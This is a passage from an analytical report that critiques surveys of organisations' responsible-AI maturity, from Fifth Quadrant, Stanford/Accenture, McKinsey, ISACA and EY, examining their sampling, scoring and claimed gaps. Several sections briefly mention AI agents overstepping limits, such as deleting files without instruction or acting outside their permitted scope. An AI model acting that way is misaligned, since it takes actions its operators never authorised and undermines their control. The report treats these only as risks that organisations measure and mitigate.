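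Weighting by size might not change the index much. In 2025, organisations with 20 to 99 employees averaged 40 and those with at least 1,000 averaged 47, so even a sample of only the smaller ones would lower the mean by just three points. The true figure for AI-using organisations of this size may well be in the low forties. The online result adds little support for that, since two unrepresentative samples can have the same mean for different reasons.

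### Which practices are missing

The differences are larger for individual practices. Fifth Quadrant's main conclusion from the online results is that commitment is running ahead of control, with organisations engaging their leaders and forming committees but neglecting the safeguards that catch failures in live systems. Here are the practices behind that conclusion, with the corresponding figures from the main survey:

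| Practice | Main survey, 2025 | Online self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging leaders on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Monitoring industry standards | 32% | 47% |
| Reviewing global best practice | 27% | 46% |
| AI risk or governance committee | 33% | 45% |
| Detecting drift and unintended consequences | 33% (listed as ongoing monitoring and testing) | 20% |
| Recourse for people harmed | 30% | 21% |
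| Oversight suited to autonomous systems | 23% | 17% |

(Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the data on which developers trained a system.)

In the online group, the four governance practices average 48% and the three safeguards 19%. In the main survey, the averages are 30% and 29%, so the gap almost disappears. This is partly because Fifth Quadrant chose practices from near the top and bottom of the online results, which guarantees a gap there. But the firm also drew a nearly opposite conclusion from the main survey, finding that documentation was common and governance was lagging. It suggested that many organisations could explain what their AI does but lacked the structures to make sure it operated responsibly.

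Other research also finds commitments without safeguards, including the gap between planning and execution that Reuel and colleagues report, so the online results look like further confirmation. They may be accurate for the organisations that took part, but they can't show that the pattern holds across Australia, because a larger survey by the same firm in the same year, with the same scoring, doesn't show it.

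Oversight suited to autonomous systems is rare in both groups. Some organisations may not need it, since only 37% of those in the main survey used AI agents and 32% used machine learning. The low figures for detecting drift are harder to excuse, because most AI systems can become less reliable after release. A third of the online group planned to introduce monitoring for drift, and the index gave those plans almost as many points as it gave the 20% of organisations that already had it.

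### Was the online group realistic about itself?

The online group rated its own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average. On a scale of 100, that is 59, which is 15 points above the measured score of 44. This gap is larger than the difference between the average scores of any two size groups or industries in the 2025 index. Fifth Quadrant says that the rating "sits close to their measured maturity" and that the organisations are not overstating their progress, but "close" understates the gap.

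The conversion is questionable, though. A score of 44 means that an organisation earned 44% of the available points for a particular list of practices, some of them only planned, whereas a rating of 5.9 is a general judgement of ability. There is no reason why an organisation with half the points should rate itself a 5, so the two averages can't show whether organisations are overconfident or realistic. Averages can also hide the fact that some organisations rate themselves far too high and others too low.

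What would help is to see whether organisations with higher ratings also have higher scores. The main survey allows a rough check, using a slightly different question about the ability to design and build responsible AI:

| Segment, 2025 | Mean measured score (out of 100) | Mean self-rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 16 | 6.5 |
| Developing | 37 | 7.3 |
| Implementing | 57 | 7.9 |
| Leading | 81 | 8.0 |

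The self-ratings rise with the measured scores, so they carry some information, but the measured score increases fivefold while the rating rises by only 1.5 points. Organisations in the Implementing and Leading segments rated themselves almost the same, although the Leading ones have about 14 more practices in place. The Emerging organisations, with four or five practices out of 45, rated themselves higher than the online group did, even though the online group's average score was almost three times theirs.

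## The Stanford and Accenture survey of 1,000 large companies

The Australian and BCG surveys compare what executives claim with what their detailed answers imply. Reuel and colleagues instead compared measured scores for organisational and operational maturity. They found 9% of companies at the top organisational level and 0.8% at the top operational level, but much of this difference could come from how they scored the answers.

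The survey ran in February and March 2024. A preprint followed in October, and the final version came out in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The main results are the same in both. The final version adds the definition of responsible AI that respondents saw, a reason for weighting all measures equally, and an acknowledgement of Accenture's financial support. It omits the charts by region. Four of the seven authors worked at Accenture, which advises companies on responsible AI.

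The survey defines responsible AI as building and using AI "with good intention" to empower employees and businesses and to have a fair and positive effect on customers and society. The definition doesn't mention testing, security or preventing harm, although many of the survey's questions do.

### Recruitment and filters

The questionnaire had 39 questions by the final paper's count. Ten checked whether the respondent and the company qualified, and 29 covered governance, risk management, safeguards, skills, regulation and generative AI. (The printed version runs to 42 numbered questions, some of which probably went only to certain companies.)

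McGuire Research, an outside firm, recruited respondents through LinkedIn, partnerships and other channels, and rewarded them for taking part. *Responsible AI*, a chapter of Stanford's AI Index (Reuel, 2024), reports that the team received 15,897 responses and kept about 1,000, or 6%. The 6% isn't a response rate, because it doesn't account for how many people McGuire invited. It also doesn't show how many responses each filter removed.

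The filters probably affected the two scores differently:

| Filter | Organisational score | Operational score |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent is a senior executive or board member | Up | Up |
| The respondent has some view of decisions on responsible AI | Up | Probably up |
| The company has annual revenue of about $500 million or more | Up | Unclear |
| The company uses AI or sells it | Up | Up |
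| The company named an AI risk or didn't rule out regulation within five years | Up | Probably up |
| The answers were not rushed or all the same | Little effect | Fewer very high and very low scores |

Reuel and colleagues describe the respondents as members of the C-suite (a company's top executives), but the questionnaire also accepted directors of AI engineering who reported to a C-suite member. Senior executives know about committees and policies, but they work less closely with the systems than engineers do. Some of them also run the responsible AI programme, so they were assessing their own work. The questions about safeguards had no "don't know" option, so executives who weren't sure had to guess, and they probably guessed in their company's favour.

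Large companies can afford committees, training and specialist staff, which raise the organisational score. The effect of size on the operational score is less certain, because a safeguard earns points only if the company requires it for all relevant AI systems, and large companies tend to have more systems. The revenue filter could therefore have widened the gap between the two scores.

The filter on risk and regulation removed a company only if the executive named no AI risks and also answered "no" when asked about regulation. The companies it removed were probably among the least prepared, though some may have had simple systems that needed little protection.

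The check for uniform answers may also have removed some good companies. An executive whose company really did require every safeguard on every system would have given the same answer for each item, as would someone clicking through to collect the reward. Reuel and colleagues don't say how many people they excluded for this reason, but with only eight companies at the top operational level, even a few would matter.

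### How the two scores work

The organisational score covers eight components: support from the chief executive and board, the governance model, risk management, risk identification, risk mitigation, monitoring, cybersecurity and training. (A table in the paper lists procurement as a ninth.) For each component, the executive picks the description that fits the company best. The five levels earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the organisational score is the average.

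The operational score starts with a list of 13 risks, from which the executive picks those that are relevant to the company. The survey then asks about measures against those risks and skips the rest. Eight of the risks have their own list of measures:

| Risk | Companies that named it | Measures on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 51% | 6 |
| Security | 47% | 5 |
| Reliability | 45% | 6 |
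| Transparency | 44% | 4 |
| Human interaction, such as misuse and over-reliance | 35% | 6 |
| Environment | 30% | 5 |
| Fairness | 29% | 5 |
| Accountability | 26% | 7 |

That makes 44 measures. Multiplying the length of each list by the share of companies that named the risk, and adding the results, gives an average of about 17 measures per company.

The other five risks have no list of their own. Four are mainly business concerns, such as damage to the brand. A third of companies named the fifth, "societal" risk, which includes threats from autonomous decisions and threats to national security. The paper puts societal and environmental wellbeing in one dimension, but all five measures there are about the environment. A company could therefore do a great deal about the risks of autonomous systems and get no credit under that heading.

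For each measure, the executive chooses between "not applied", "assess", "ad-hoc", "rolling out" and "fully operationalized". The last answer scores 100 and the other four score 0. The operational score is the average over all the measures the survey asked about. Reuel and colleagues weighted all the measures equally because, they argued, a measure's importance often depends on the context.

The questionnaire defines "fully operationalized" as "We require this measure to be implemented for all our relevant AI models/systems". This definition is strict about coverage, but a company can require all its teams to test for misuse without knowing whether they do, so even the operational score partly measures policy.

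Both scores use the same boundaries between levels:

| Level | Score | Companies, organisational | Companies, operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0–12.5 | 0% | 9.3% |
| 2. Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| 3. Determined | 37.5–62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| 4. Managed | 62.5–87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| 5. Optimized | 87.5–100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

The mean operational score was around 35, and 7% of companies scored zero. The paper doesn't state the mean organisational score, but its regression results imply that it was about 70.

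Accenture's *From compliance to confidence*, a report for business readers, presents the same data more favourably. It merges the two lowest levels, adds a third score for generative AI and weights the three scores equally. On this combined index, 8% of companies are at the first of four stages, 78% at the second, 14% at the third and none at the fourth. Accenture describes the 78% as having "established a responsible AI program". On the operational score alone, 53% of companies are at the first stage, so most of these reach a higher stage on the combined index because of their other scores. Accenture does warn that the index hides this difference.

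### Does the gap come from the scoring?

Reuel and colleagues interpret the difference between 9% and 0.8% as a gap between planning and execution. They warn that companies may look better prepared than they are. Their interpretation is plausible, but only the organisational score includes credit for partial progress.

A company that gives the second-best answer to every question in the survey gets an organisational score of 75, which puts it at level 4, and an operational score of 0, which puts it at level 1. The company is equally far along in both areas, so the difference comes entirely from how the survey scores the answers. For example, a company gets 75 points for "rolling out" a risk management framework but none for "rolling out" defences against attacks on its models.

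The paper's charts make it possible to estimate how much this matters. For two of the risks, they give the full spread of answers for each measure. Here are the averages over the six measures on each list, with the points the answers would earn if the operational score also had five steps:

| Answer | Points if graded | Data governance | Human interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully operationalized | 100 | 46% | 45% |
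| Rolling out | 75 | 33% | 32% |
| Ad-hoc | 50 | 14% | 18% |
| Assess | 25 | 6% | 4% |
| Not applied | 0 | under 1% | under 1% |
| **Mean, all-or-nothing** | | **46** | **45** |
| **Mean, graded** | | **about 80** | **about 80** |

With graded points, both lists average about 80, higher than the organisational mean of 70. These 12 measures are more widely adopted than most of the other 32, so the overall figure would be lower. If the incomplete answers on the other lists were distributed in the same way, the operational mean would rise from 35 to about 75, and the gap would disappear.

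Giving 75 points to a process that the company is still rolling out may be too generous, because the same answer earns only 50 in the organisational questions on monitoring and risk identification. With 50 points for "rolling out", 25 for "ad-hoc" and none for "assess", the operational mean would be about 60, and the gap would be 10 points instead of 35.

The same test can be applied to three of the organisational components, for which the paper gives the full spread of answers. The top description was the choice of 26% of executives for support from the chief executive and board, 23% for risk identification and 27% for training. If only that description earned points, these components would average about 26, which is below the operational mean. If the top two descriptions both earned full points, they would average 67. Giving both full points is arguably fairer for risk identification, where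 both describe a process that is fully in operation.

The gap could be large, small or reversed, depending on which answers count as equivalent, and the survey doesn't establish which do. The 9% and the 0.8% are therefore not good evidence that companies are worse at execution than at planning. A better test would measure a policy and its matching safeguard on the same scale. For example, researchers could ask companies whether their incident response plan covers all, some or none of their AI systems, and whether staff have rehearsed the plan for all, some or none of them.

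Accenture makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity, reporting that 71% of companies had a response plan for AI incidents, while 40% had a dedicated team. The 71% includes companies that chose either of the top two descriptions, but the 40% includes only those that chose the top answer. Only companies that had named security as a risk were asked about a dedicated team.

Reuel and colleagues also point out that no company reached the top level on both scores. This is very weak evidence that the scores are related, because only eight companies reached the top operational level. If the scores were unrelated, each of those eight would have a 9% chance of also being at the top organisational level, and there would be a nearly 50% chance that none of them was.

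Even so, all-or-nothing scoring has a clear advantage for safety, because a filter that covers half of a company's systems does not protect people who use the other half. By that standard the operational result is still worrying, because executives reported that their companies required, on average, about a third of the relevant measures for all relevant systems.

### Why naming more risks can lower the score

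In the survey, each company answers questions only about measures for the risks it names, so a company can report more working measures than another and still score lower. In an invented example, one company names few risks and answers questions about 8 measures. It has 4 of them fully in operation and scores 50. Another names many risks and answers questions about 20 measures. It has 8 of them fully in operation and scores 40.

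(The first company may have other measures that the survey never asked about. A bank that doesn't name security as an AI risk probably still uses multi-factor authentication.)

The score can also fall when a company identifies a new risk. Suppose the first company realises that its chatbot could mislead customers and adds human interaction to its list of risks. Its score then covers six more measures, none of which it has introduced yet. The score drops from 50 to 29, and the company moves from level 3 to level 2, although its systems are as safe as before. A company could therefore raise its score by naming only the risks it had already dealt with.

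Reuel and colleagues found that operational scores were 0.65 points lower on average for each additional risk (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.24). They suggest that companies with many risks find them harder to manage because of the complexity and resources involved. That could be true, but the effect is tiny, since the number of risks accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in scores.

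Companies that name many risks can score lower even if they are just as diligent as the others, because adoption varies between the lists of measures. The accountability list is the longest and has the lowest adoption, at about 27% on average. Only a quarter of companies named that risk, and those that name many risks are more likely to include it. If companies were equally likely to have any given measure in operation, those that named ten risks would score the same on average as those that named two. Scores may also be lower because companies recognise risks before they have done anything about them.

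The regression can also support the opposite conclusion. It predicts a score of 37.5 for a company that names three risks and 35.5 for one that names six. At the average of 3.8 measures per risk, the first company would have about 4 of 11 measures in operation and the second about 8 of 23. The second company scores slightly lower even though it reports nearly twice as many measures in operation.

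Companies named 4.4 of the 13 risks on average, and Accenture's report concludes that most of them seem to be underestimating their exposure. But a mining company that uses AI only to predict when its pumps will fail may have just a few of these risks. To show that companies underestimate their exposure, somebody would have to look at what their systems do.

### The result on regulation may be backwards

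Reuel and colleagues report that companies with more exposure to AI regulation scored lower on both scales, and they take this as a sign that regulation complicates the work. However, the result may be the reverse, with lower scores at companies that have less exposure. In the preprint, they number the answers to the question about regulation as follows: "already subject to regulation" is 1, "within 3 years" is 2, "within 5 years" is 3, "no" is 4 and "unsure" is 5. A higher number therefore mostly means less regulation.

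In the regression, scores fall by 2.1 points on the organisational scale and 2.3 on the operational one for each step up in this number. Unless the team reversed the numbering before the analysis, which neither version mentions, the companies already under regulation scored highest, with predicted scores six to seven points above those of companies that expected no regulation. This is the opposite of what the paper says, though it wouldn't prove that regulation improves practice, since regulated companies may differ in other ways.

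### How far to trust the answers

Some of the answers are hard to believe. Among companies that named accountability as a risk, 37% said they required outside audits of all relevant AI systems, but only 22% required logs of what the systems produce. Logging is much cheaper than an audit, and an auditor would normally ask to see the logs. Some executives may have been thinking of their ordinary financial or security audits.

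Very few companies reported doing nothing. On the data governance and human interaction lists, fewer than 1% of answers were "not applied", and no executive said that the chief executive and board had no involvement in responsible AI. The filters explain part of this. The format probably explains some of the rest, because the options run from worst to best and respondents can easily see which ones look good.

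Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out smaller companies, that the answers are subjective and may vary with culture, and that surveys tend to produce more positive answers than other methods. They list social desirability, convenience sampling, non-response and self-selection as sources of bias, and note that some questions should perhaps have had a "not applicable" option. They say more clearly in the final version than in the preprint that the sample doesn't represent the whole population of interest.

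To reduce these biases, they kept the answers anonymous, tested the questionnaire in advance, used indirect questions, checked how long people took and reverse-coded some items, meaning they worded them so that agreement was the bad answer, to catch people who agree with everything. Anonymity should help with executives who want to impress others, and timing checks catch careless respondents, but neither helps with executives who have too optimistic a view of their own company. In the printed questionnaire, the questions behind the two scores all list their answers from worst to best, so reverse-coding doesn't seem to have protected the scores.

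The paper also contains reporting mistakes. The main text gives 25% as the share of companies with a dedicated responsible AI role among their top executives and 46% as the share with an AI ethics board, while a chart in the appendix gives 42% and 25% respectively. The chart is probably right, because the main text leaves out governance committees, the most common answer in the appendix. The main text also describes human interaction as the least developed area of operational maturity, although accountability is lower in the paper's charts. These mistakes don't affect the two main scores, but any single percentage from the paper is worth checking against the appendix before quoting it.

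### Who companies think should handle the risks of generative AI

The survey also asked who should deal with the risks of generative AI, and 88% of companies put the responsibility on the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. If companies act on this view, safety could suffer, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests but usually can't see which databases a customer has connected it to or who is allowed to use it. When the customer-service system gives out other people's details, the fault could easily be in its connection to a database rather than in the model.

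The wording of the question makes the result harder to interpret. Executives rated their agreement with a statement that model developers, rather than the organisations using the models, "will be responsible" for mitigating all the associated risks. Some may have read this as a prediction about the law, and others as a view about who should do the work. People also tend to agree with statements in this format.

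In the same list, 72% of the companies agreed with a second statement, that employees and end users would play a pivotal role in finding and reducing risks, so at least 60% must have agreed with both. (Accenture gives 92% for what seems to be the same question, which would raise the minimum to 80%.) The two views are compatible if the developer carries the legal responsibility while staff watch for errors, but it is unlikely that most of these companies planned to leave everything to the developer.

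The safeguards that companies had put in place are more informative. According to Accenture, 52% of companies using generative AI had no measures for monitoring it, a job the developer can't fully do for them. Reuel and colleagues suggest that confusion about responsibility may partly explain the low operational scores. If so, the 12% of companies that didn't put the responsibility on developers should have more safeguards than the rest, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups.

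## The McKinsey surveys used by Stanford's AI Index

The consultancy McKinsey has run its AI Trust Maturity Survey twice, and the average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a scale that ends at 4. Stanford HAI worked with McKinsey on both waves and reports them in its AI Index. The rise may not mean that companies got better at managing AI, because McKinsey changed the questionnaire between the waves and may also have changed who answered it.

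### Two waves, three year labels

According to *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025), the first wave surveyed 759 business leaders in 38 countries who worked in law, data and AI, engineering, risk, finance and other fields. The survey defined responsible AI as a framework for developing and deploying AI in a "safe, trustworthy, and ethical manner", whereas the definition in the Stanford and Accenture survey does not mention safety.

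McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that the second wave covered about 500 organisations. Respondents were directly responsible for AI governance, risk management or AI investment decisions, or had expertise in these areas.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Year according to McKinsey | 2025 | 2026 |
| Year according to Stanford HAI | 2024 | 2025 |
| When people answered | 2024, months not stated | December 2025 to January 2026 |
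| Respondents | 759 | About 500 |
| Dimensions | Strategy; risk management; data and technology; operating model | Strategy; risk management; data and technology; governance; governance and controls for AI agents |
| Average score | 2.0 | 2.3 |

McKinsey seems to date each wave by the year it published the results, while Stanford HAI uses the year the survey began. The bank MUFG (2026) reproduces figures that Stanford HAI labels 2025 and attributes them to the survey of December 2025 to January 2026, so the two labels refer to the same wave.

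The average for "2025" is therefore 2.0 in McKinsey's article and 2.3 in the AI Index. Stanford HAI itself mistakenly gives both numbers as the 2025 average in one sentence. Anyone who combines the two publications could easily mistake the two surveys for three years of data. The time between the waves is also uncertain and could be anything from about one year to nearly two.

Stanford HAI describes four levels. At level 1, an organisation has developed basic practices, and at level 2 it is integrating them into its work. At level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive programme that anticipates problems. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* gives the scale as 0 to 4, so an organisation with no practices presumably scores below 1.

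### Could the new dimension explain the rise?

The first wave scored four dimensions, which McKinsey divided into 21 parts. The second scored five, because McKinsey added one covering governance and controls for AI agents. McKinsey also replaced "operating model" with "governance", and the questions behind the two may differ.

Adding a dimension can move an average when nothing else has changed. Here is an invented organisation, assuming that the overall score is a plain average of the dimensions:

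| Dimension | Four dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Risk management | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Data and technology | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Operating model or governance | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Controls for AI agents | Not scored | 1.5 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **1.9** |

The organisation's practices have not changed, but its score drops because the new questions cover something it does badly. If it had scored 3.5 on controls for agents, its average would have risen to 2.3, the same rise that McKinsey reports.

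In the real survey, controls for agents can't have scored close to 3.5, because McKinsey reports that only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher on that dimension. Even if all of them were at level 4 and everyone else at level 2, the dimension would average 2.6. Adding it to four dimensions that average 2.0 would raise the overall score by only about 0.1. McKinsey also describes controls for agents as lagging behind, so the new dimension probably lowered the average. In that case, the other four dimensions improved by more than 0.3.

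The effect of replacing "operating model" with "governance" is harder to assess. If the new questions were easier and organisations scored one level higher on them, the overall average would rise by 0.2.

### Could a change in respondents explain it?

The share of respondents whose organisation had no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. (Stanford HAI takes this from a question about the effects of such policies, which included an option for organisations that hadn't implemented any.) Many organisations may have adopted policies, but stricter screening of respondents could also have lowered the share. Organisations without policies are less likely to have someone in charge of AI governance, so McKinsey would have reached fewer of them if it screened for such people more strictly in the second wave.

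This could have a large effect on the average. Suppose that in both waves, organisations without policies average 1.1 and the rest average 2.3. The overall average is 2.0 when 24% of organisations have no policies, and just under 2.2 when 11% have none. That difference is about half of the reported rise, and it occurs without any organisation changing anything.

The screening may not have changed. McKinsey describes the first group by profession and the second by responsibility, but the two descriptions could fit similar people. A shift in the mix of regions can't fully explain the rise in the average, because the average rose in every region that Stanford HAI reports.

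Other publishers are more careful about comparing survey waves. Just Capital (2026), which surveys attitudes to AI, excluded people who don't use or care about AI, about 28% of the original population, from the second wave of its public poll. It told readers to treat differences between the waves as a general direction, not precise trends. Stanford HAI, by contrast, presents McKinsey's second wave as allowing year-over-year comparisons for the first time.

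### Could it be chance?

Random variation between samples is the easiest explanation to rule out. If the scores in both waves have the same standard deviation *s*, and the samples have *n* and *m* respondents, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the averages is roughly 1.96 × *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*).

McKinsey hasn't given the standard deviation, but it reported that about 36% of first-wave respondents were at level 2. One distribution that fits is 35% at level 1, 36% at level 2, 23% at level 3 and 6% at level 4, which has an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.9. If we assume a standard deviation of 1.0 to be cautious, the margin of error is 0.09 for a single average from 500 respondents and 0.11 for the difference between the waves, well below the rise of 0.3.

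Even the widest possible spread, with half the organisations at 0 and half at 4, would give a margin of only 0.23. (Rounding adds some uncertainty, because averages of 2.04 and 2.26 would also appear as 2.0 and 2.3.)

But the formula assumes random samples, and nothing McKinsey or Stanford HAI has published suggests that these were random. The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives dates, sample size and weighting for a different McKinsey survey, on the general state of AI, but not for this one.

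### What would settle the question

McKinsey and Stanford HAI would have to publish both questionnaires and recalculate the second average using only the questions that appeared in both waves. They would also have to say how they recruited and screened respondents, and publish the average and spread for each dimension. They could then compare organisations of the same size, industry and country. The best evidence would come from any organisations that answered both surveys.

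It is also unclear whether McKinsey rescored the first wave. Its original article gave the United States a score of 2.4, but Stanford HAI now gives North America 2.1 for the same wave.

For now, some improvement seems likely, because adding agent controls probably made the rise smaller. It is not known how much of the 0.3 rise reflects better practice. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8%.

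### Which dimensions lag behind

Strategy, governance and controls for agents lag behind other areas. In each of the three, only about 30% of organisations rated themselves at level 3 or higher, which means having all the necessary practices in place. The lag in agent controls is a direct safety concern, because an agent can act on other systems before anyone has read its output.

McKinsey concludes that technical and risk management capabilities are advancing faster than oversight. Reuel and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Stanford and Accenture survey, where organisational maturity was ahead of operational maturity. Reuel reports the same pattern in that survey's second round, which covered 1,500 companies in early 2025.

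The two surveys categorise practices differently. Reuel and colleagues count risk management as organisational, whereas McKinsey groups it with the areas where companies are doing well. Reuel and colleagues also used all-or-nothing scoring, which lowered the scores for operational maturity. The disagreement between the surveys is another reason not to say that companies in general are better at policies than at safeguards, or the reverse.

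### Risks that organisations recognise but don't mitigate

The survey also asked respondents which AI risks were relevant to their organisation and which ones it was actively mitigating. These are some of the second-wave answers in Stanford HAI's chart:

| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
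| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |

No risk on the chart has a wider gap than unintended actions, which would include an agent deleting files without being told to. About a third of the organisations that considered this risk relevant were not actively mitigating it, assuming that those mitigating it also considered it relevant. McKinsey's article describes the gaps for intellectual property and privacy as especially pronounced but doesn't mention this one.

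The small gap for inaccuracy is weak evidence that organisations handle this risk well, because "actively mitigating" can mean anything from small print telling users to check the answers to automated testing of every release. The question counts organisations that take any such step and doesn't measure whether the step works.

A gap also appears only when an organisation recognises the risk. The 56% that didn't consider unintended actions relevant may include some that run no agents and some that haven't thought about the problem. As with the Stanford and Accenture scores, organisations that start to take a new risk seriously will look worse at first.

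Unintended actions and "resource misuse" were new to the list in the second wave, which went from 13 risks to 15. This is a real example of how a change in the questionnaire can hide a trend. Adding up the percentages for all the risks gives the average number per respondent:

| | First wave, 13 risks | Second wave, same 13 risks | Second wave, all 15 risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
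| Actively mitigated | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| **Gap** | **1.3** | **1.0** | **1.2** |

The gap shrank by almost a quarter on the original 13 risks, but hardly changed with the two new ones included. Stanford HAI writes that awareness of risk rose, and it did for inaccuracy and cybersecurity, but respondents named slightly fewer of the original risks overall. Some of them may have ticked a new option in place of an old one, which would affect even the comparison of the original 13.

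### Knowledge and training

In the second wave, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to responsible AI, up from 51% in the first. Budget constraints came next at 48%, followed by regulatory uncertainty at 41%. Only 14% cited a lack of executive support.

More organisations reported a lack of knowledge even as the average maturity score rose. This may be because people often discover what they don't know only once they start the work, and because controlling agents takes skills that few organisations needed two years earlier. The answers don't show who lacks the knowledge. A shortage of engineers who can test an agent is probably more dangerous than having office staff who haven't read the AI policy.

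### Named owners and higher scores

McKinsey reports that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI scored higher. Those that assigned it to AI-specific governance roles or to internal audit and ethics teams had the highest average, 2.6, while organisations with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. State of AI's *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem* (2026), a summary of the survey, attributes this 0.8-point difference to having a named owner.

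The 0.8 compares the best group with the worst. In Stanford HAI's chart, AI-specific roles were in charge at 17% of organisations and audit or ethics teams at 5%, about 110 organisations in total. Another 5%, or about 25 organisations, had no function in charge. Most of the rest put information security, risk and compliance, data, engineering or legal teams in charge.

For the whole sample to average 2.3, these remaining organisations must average about 2.2. Together, all organisations with an owner therefore average about 2.3, which is about 0.5 higher than the 1.8 average for those without one. With only 25 organisations without an owner and a standard deviation of 1.0, the margin of error on their average is about 0.4 in either direction.

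The difference probably isn't due to chance, but a survey taken at one moment can't show what caused it. Having a named owner may improve an organisation's practices, or the organisation may build up its programme first and create the job once there is enough to manage. Large or heavily regulated organisations may also have both an owner and better practices because they have more money or more to lose.

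Part of the link may also come from how the score is calculated. One of the five dimensions is governance, which very likely covers who is accountable. If having no owner lowers an organisation's governance score by two levels, its overall score drops by 0.4 even if its scores on the other four dimensions stay the same.

The ratings may also depend on who filled in the survey. Where an organisation has a head of AI governance, that person may well have answered, and so rated their own work. An organisation without one must have sent the survey to somebody with less reason to rate it favourably.

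Following the same organisations over time would give much better evidence. If those that appointed an owner between waves improved more than similar ones that didn't, it would be reasonable to attribute some of the improvement to the appointment. Appointing an owner is sensible anyway, because somebody needs the authority to switch off a system that is leaking customers' details, and it is better to decide who before a leak happens.

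### McKinsey's interest and Stanford's contribution

McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it stands to gain if they spend more on managing AI. Its first article lists professional services among organisations' planned investments, and both articles link spending on responsible AI to business benefits. The second ends with the claim that the necessary capabilities "are not something that you can buy and install" and require a combination of policies, processes, people and technology. This may well be true, but McKinsey also has a commercial interest in its clients believing it.

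This is a reason to look closely at which comparisons McKinsey chose to highlight, such as the 2.6 against 1.8, but it doesn't mean the numbers are wrong.

Stanford HAI makes that easier by charting the answers to individual questions for both waves, including how many organisations had no owner and which risks were new to the list. It doesn't provide an independent check, though. McKinsey supplied the data, and all four people who wrote McKinsey's 2026 article are among the contributors that Stanford HAI lists for its chapter on responsible AI. The 2025 edition's short note on the survey's method repeats McKinsey's own description almost word for word.

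Stanford HAI also introduced at least one mistake. It wrote in the chapter highlights that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%", but in the chart, the share of organisations that put such roles in charge of AI governance rose from 14% to 17%. With samples of this size, a three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

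## Surveys that ask about specific controls and incidents

Some surveys don't score organisations but ask whether they can stop a system that is leaking customers' details, which can't be inferred from an average score of 2.3. The answers are still self-reports, but nobody has to decide how many points each one is worth, and a "no" clearly means that the organisation couldn't stop such a system in an emergency.

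### Stopping a system and explaining the failure

ISACA polled 681 European professionals from 6 to 22 February 2026, and 59% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system. Another 21% said within half an hour, and the remaining 20% presumably gave a longer time or said their organisation couldn't do it. The respondents included auditors, security staff, and people working in privacy and emerging technology. ISACA's announcement paraphrases the questions instead of printing them.

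ISACA takes this to suggest that at most organisations a compromised system could keep running for more than half an hour. The figures don't show that, because organisations whose respondents answered "don't know" may be able to stop their systems within that time. The share of organisations that can do so could be anywhere from 21%, if none of the "don't know" group can, to 80%, if all of them can. Among respondents who gave another answer, about half said within half an hour.

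A "don't know" answer is still informative, because the time it takes to stop a system includes the time it takes to find somebody who knows how, and security and audit staff are among the first people a worried colleague would call. An organisation that had rehearsed a shutdown would also be able to tell them how long it takes. This reasoning applies more to security specialists than to privacy lawyers, and ISACA's announcement doesn't split the answers by role. Some respondents may also have had no single answer, because their organisation can switch off its own chatbot in a minute but has no control over a model inside a supplier's software.

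Other surveys make organisations look much more certain. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* describes one that asked how fast companies could detect and contain an AI agent acting outside its permitted scope. About 32% said within minutes, nearly 55% said it would take hours and manual steps, 8% said they would find out at a scheduled review, and 4% said only after measurable damage. These answers add up to about 99%, so either almost everyone knew or "don't know" wasn't an option. The question and the respondents differ from ISACA's, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a drop in uncertainty from 59% to 1%, so some of the 55% were probably guessing.

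ISACA also found that 42% of respondents were confident their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators, with 11% completely confident. This question is weaker than the one about halting a system, because people can be confident without ever having investigated an incident. A more useful question would be whether the organisation keeps the logs an investigator would need.

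ISACA, which sells training and credentials in this field, concludes in its announcement that organisations need more qualified professionals. Its commercial interest is no reason to doubt the 59% figure. But a shutdown drill would cost less than training or hiring more professionals, so it makes sense to try that first.

Few organisations seem to have tested a response plan for AI failures. The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior leaders in February and March 2026, according to Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* reports that only one in five organisations had tested such a plan. In the Stanford and Accenture survey, 71% of companies said they had a response plan for AI incidents. The samples are different, so the two figures don't show how many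 plans go untested, but asking whether a plan has been tested is clearly a stricter measure than asking whether one exists.

### Policies, detection and bypassed rules

In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY published a survey of 202 people at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. EY (2026) describes them as senior AI executives. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, lists the main results:

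| Result | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a formal AI governance policy | 98% | Policy |
| The company can't detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems | 26% | Capability |
| Somebody bypassed governance at some point to meet a deadline | 47% | Behaviour |
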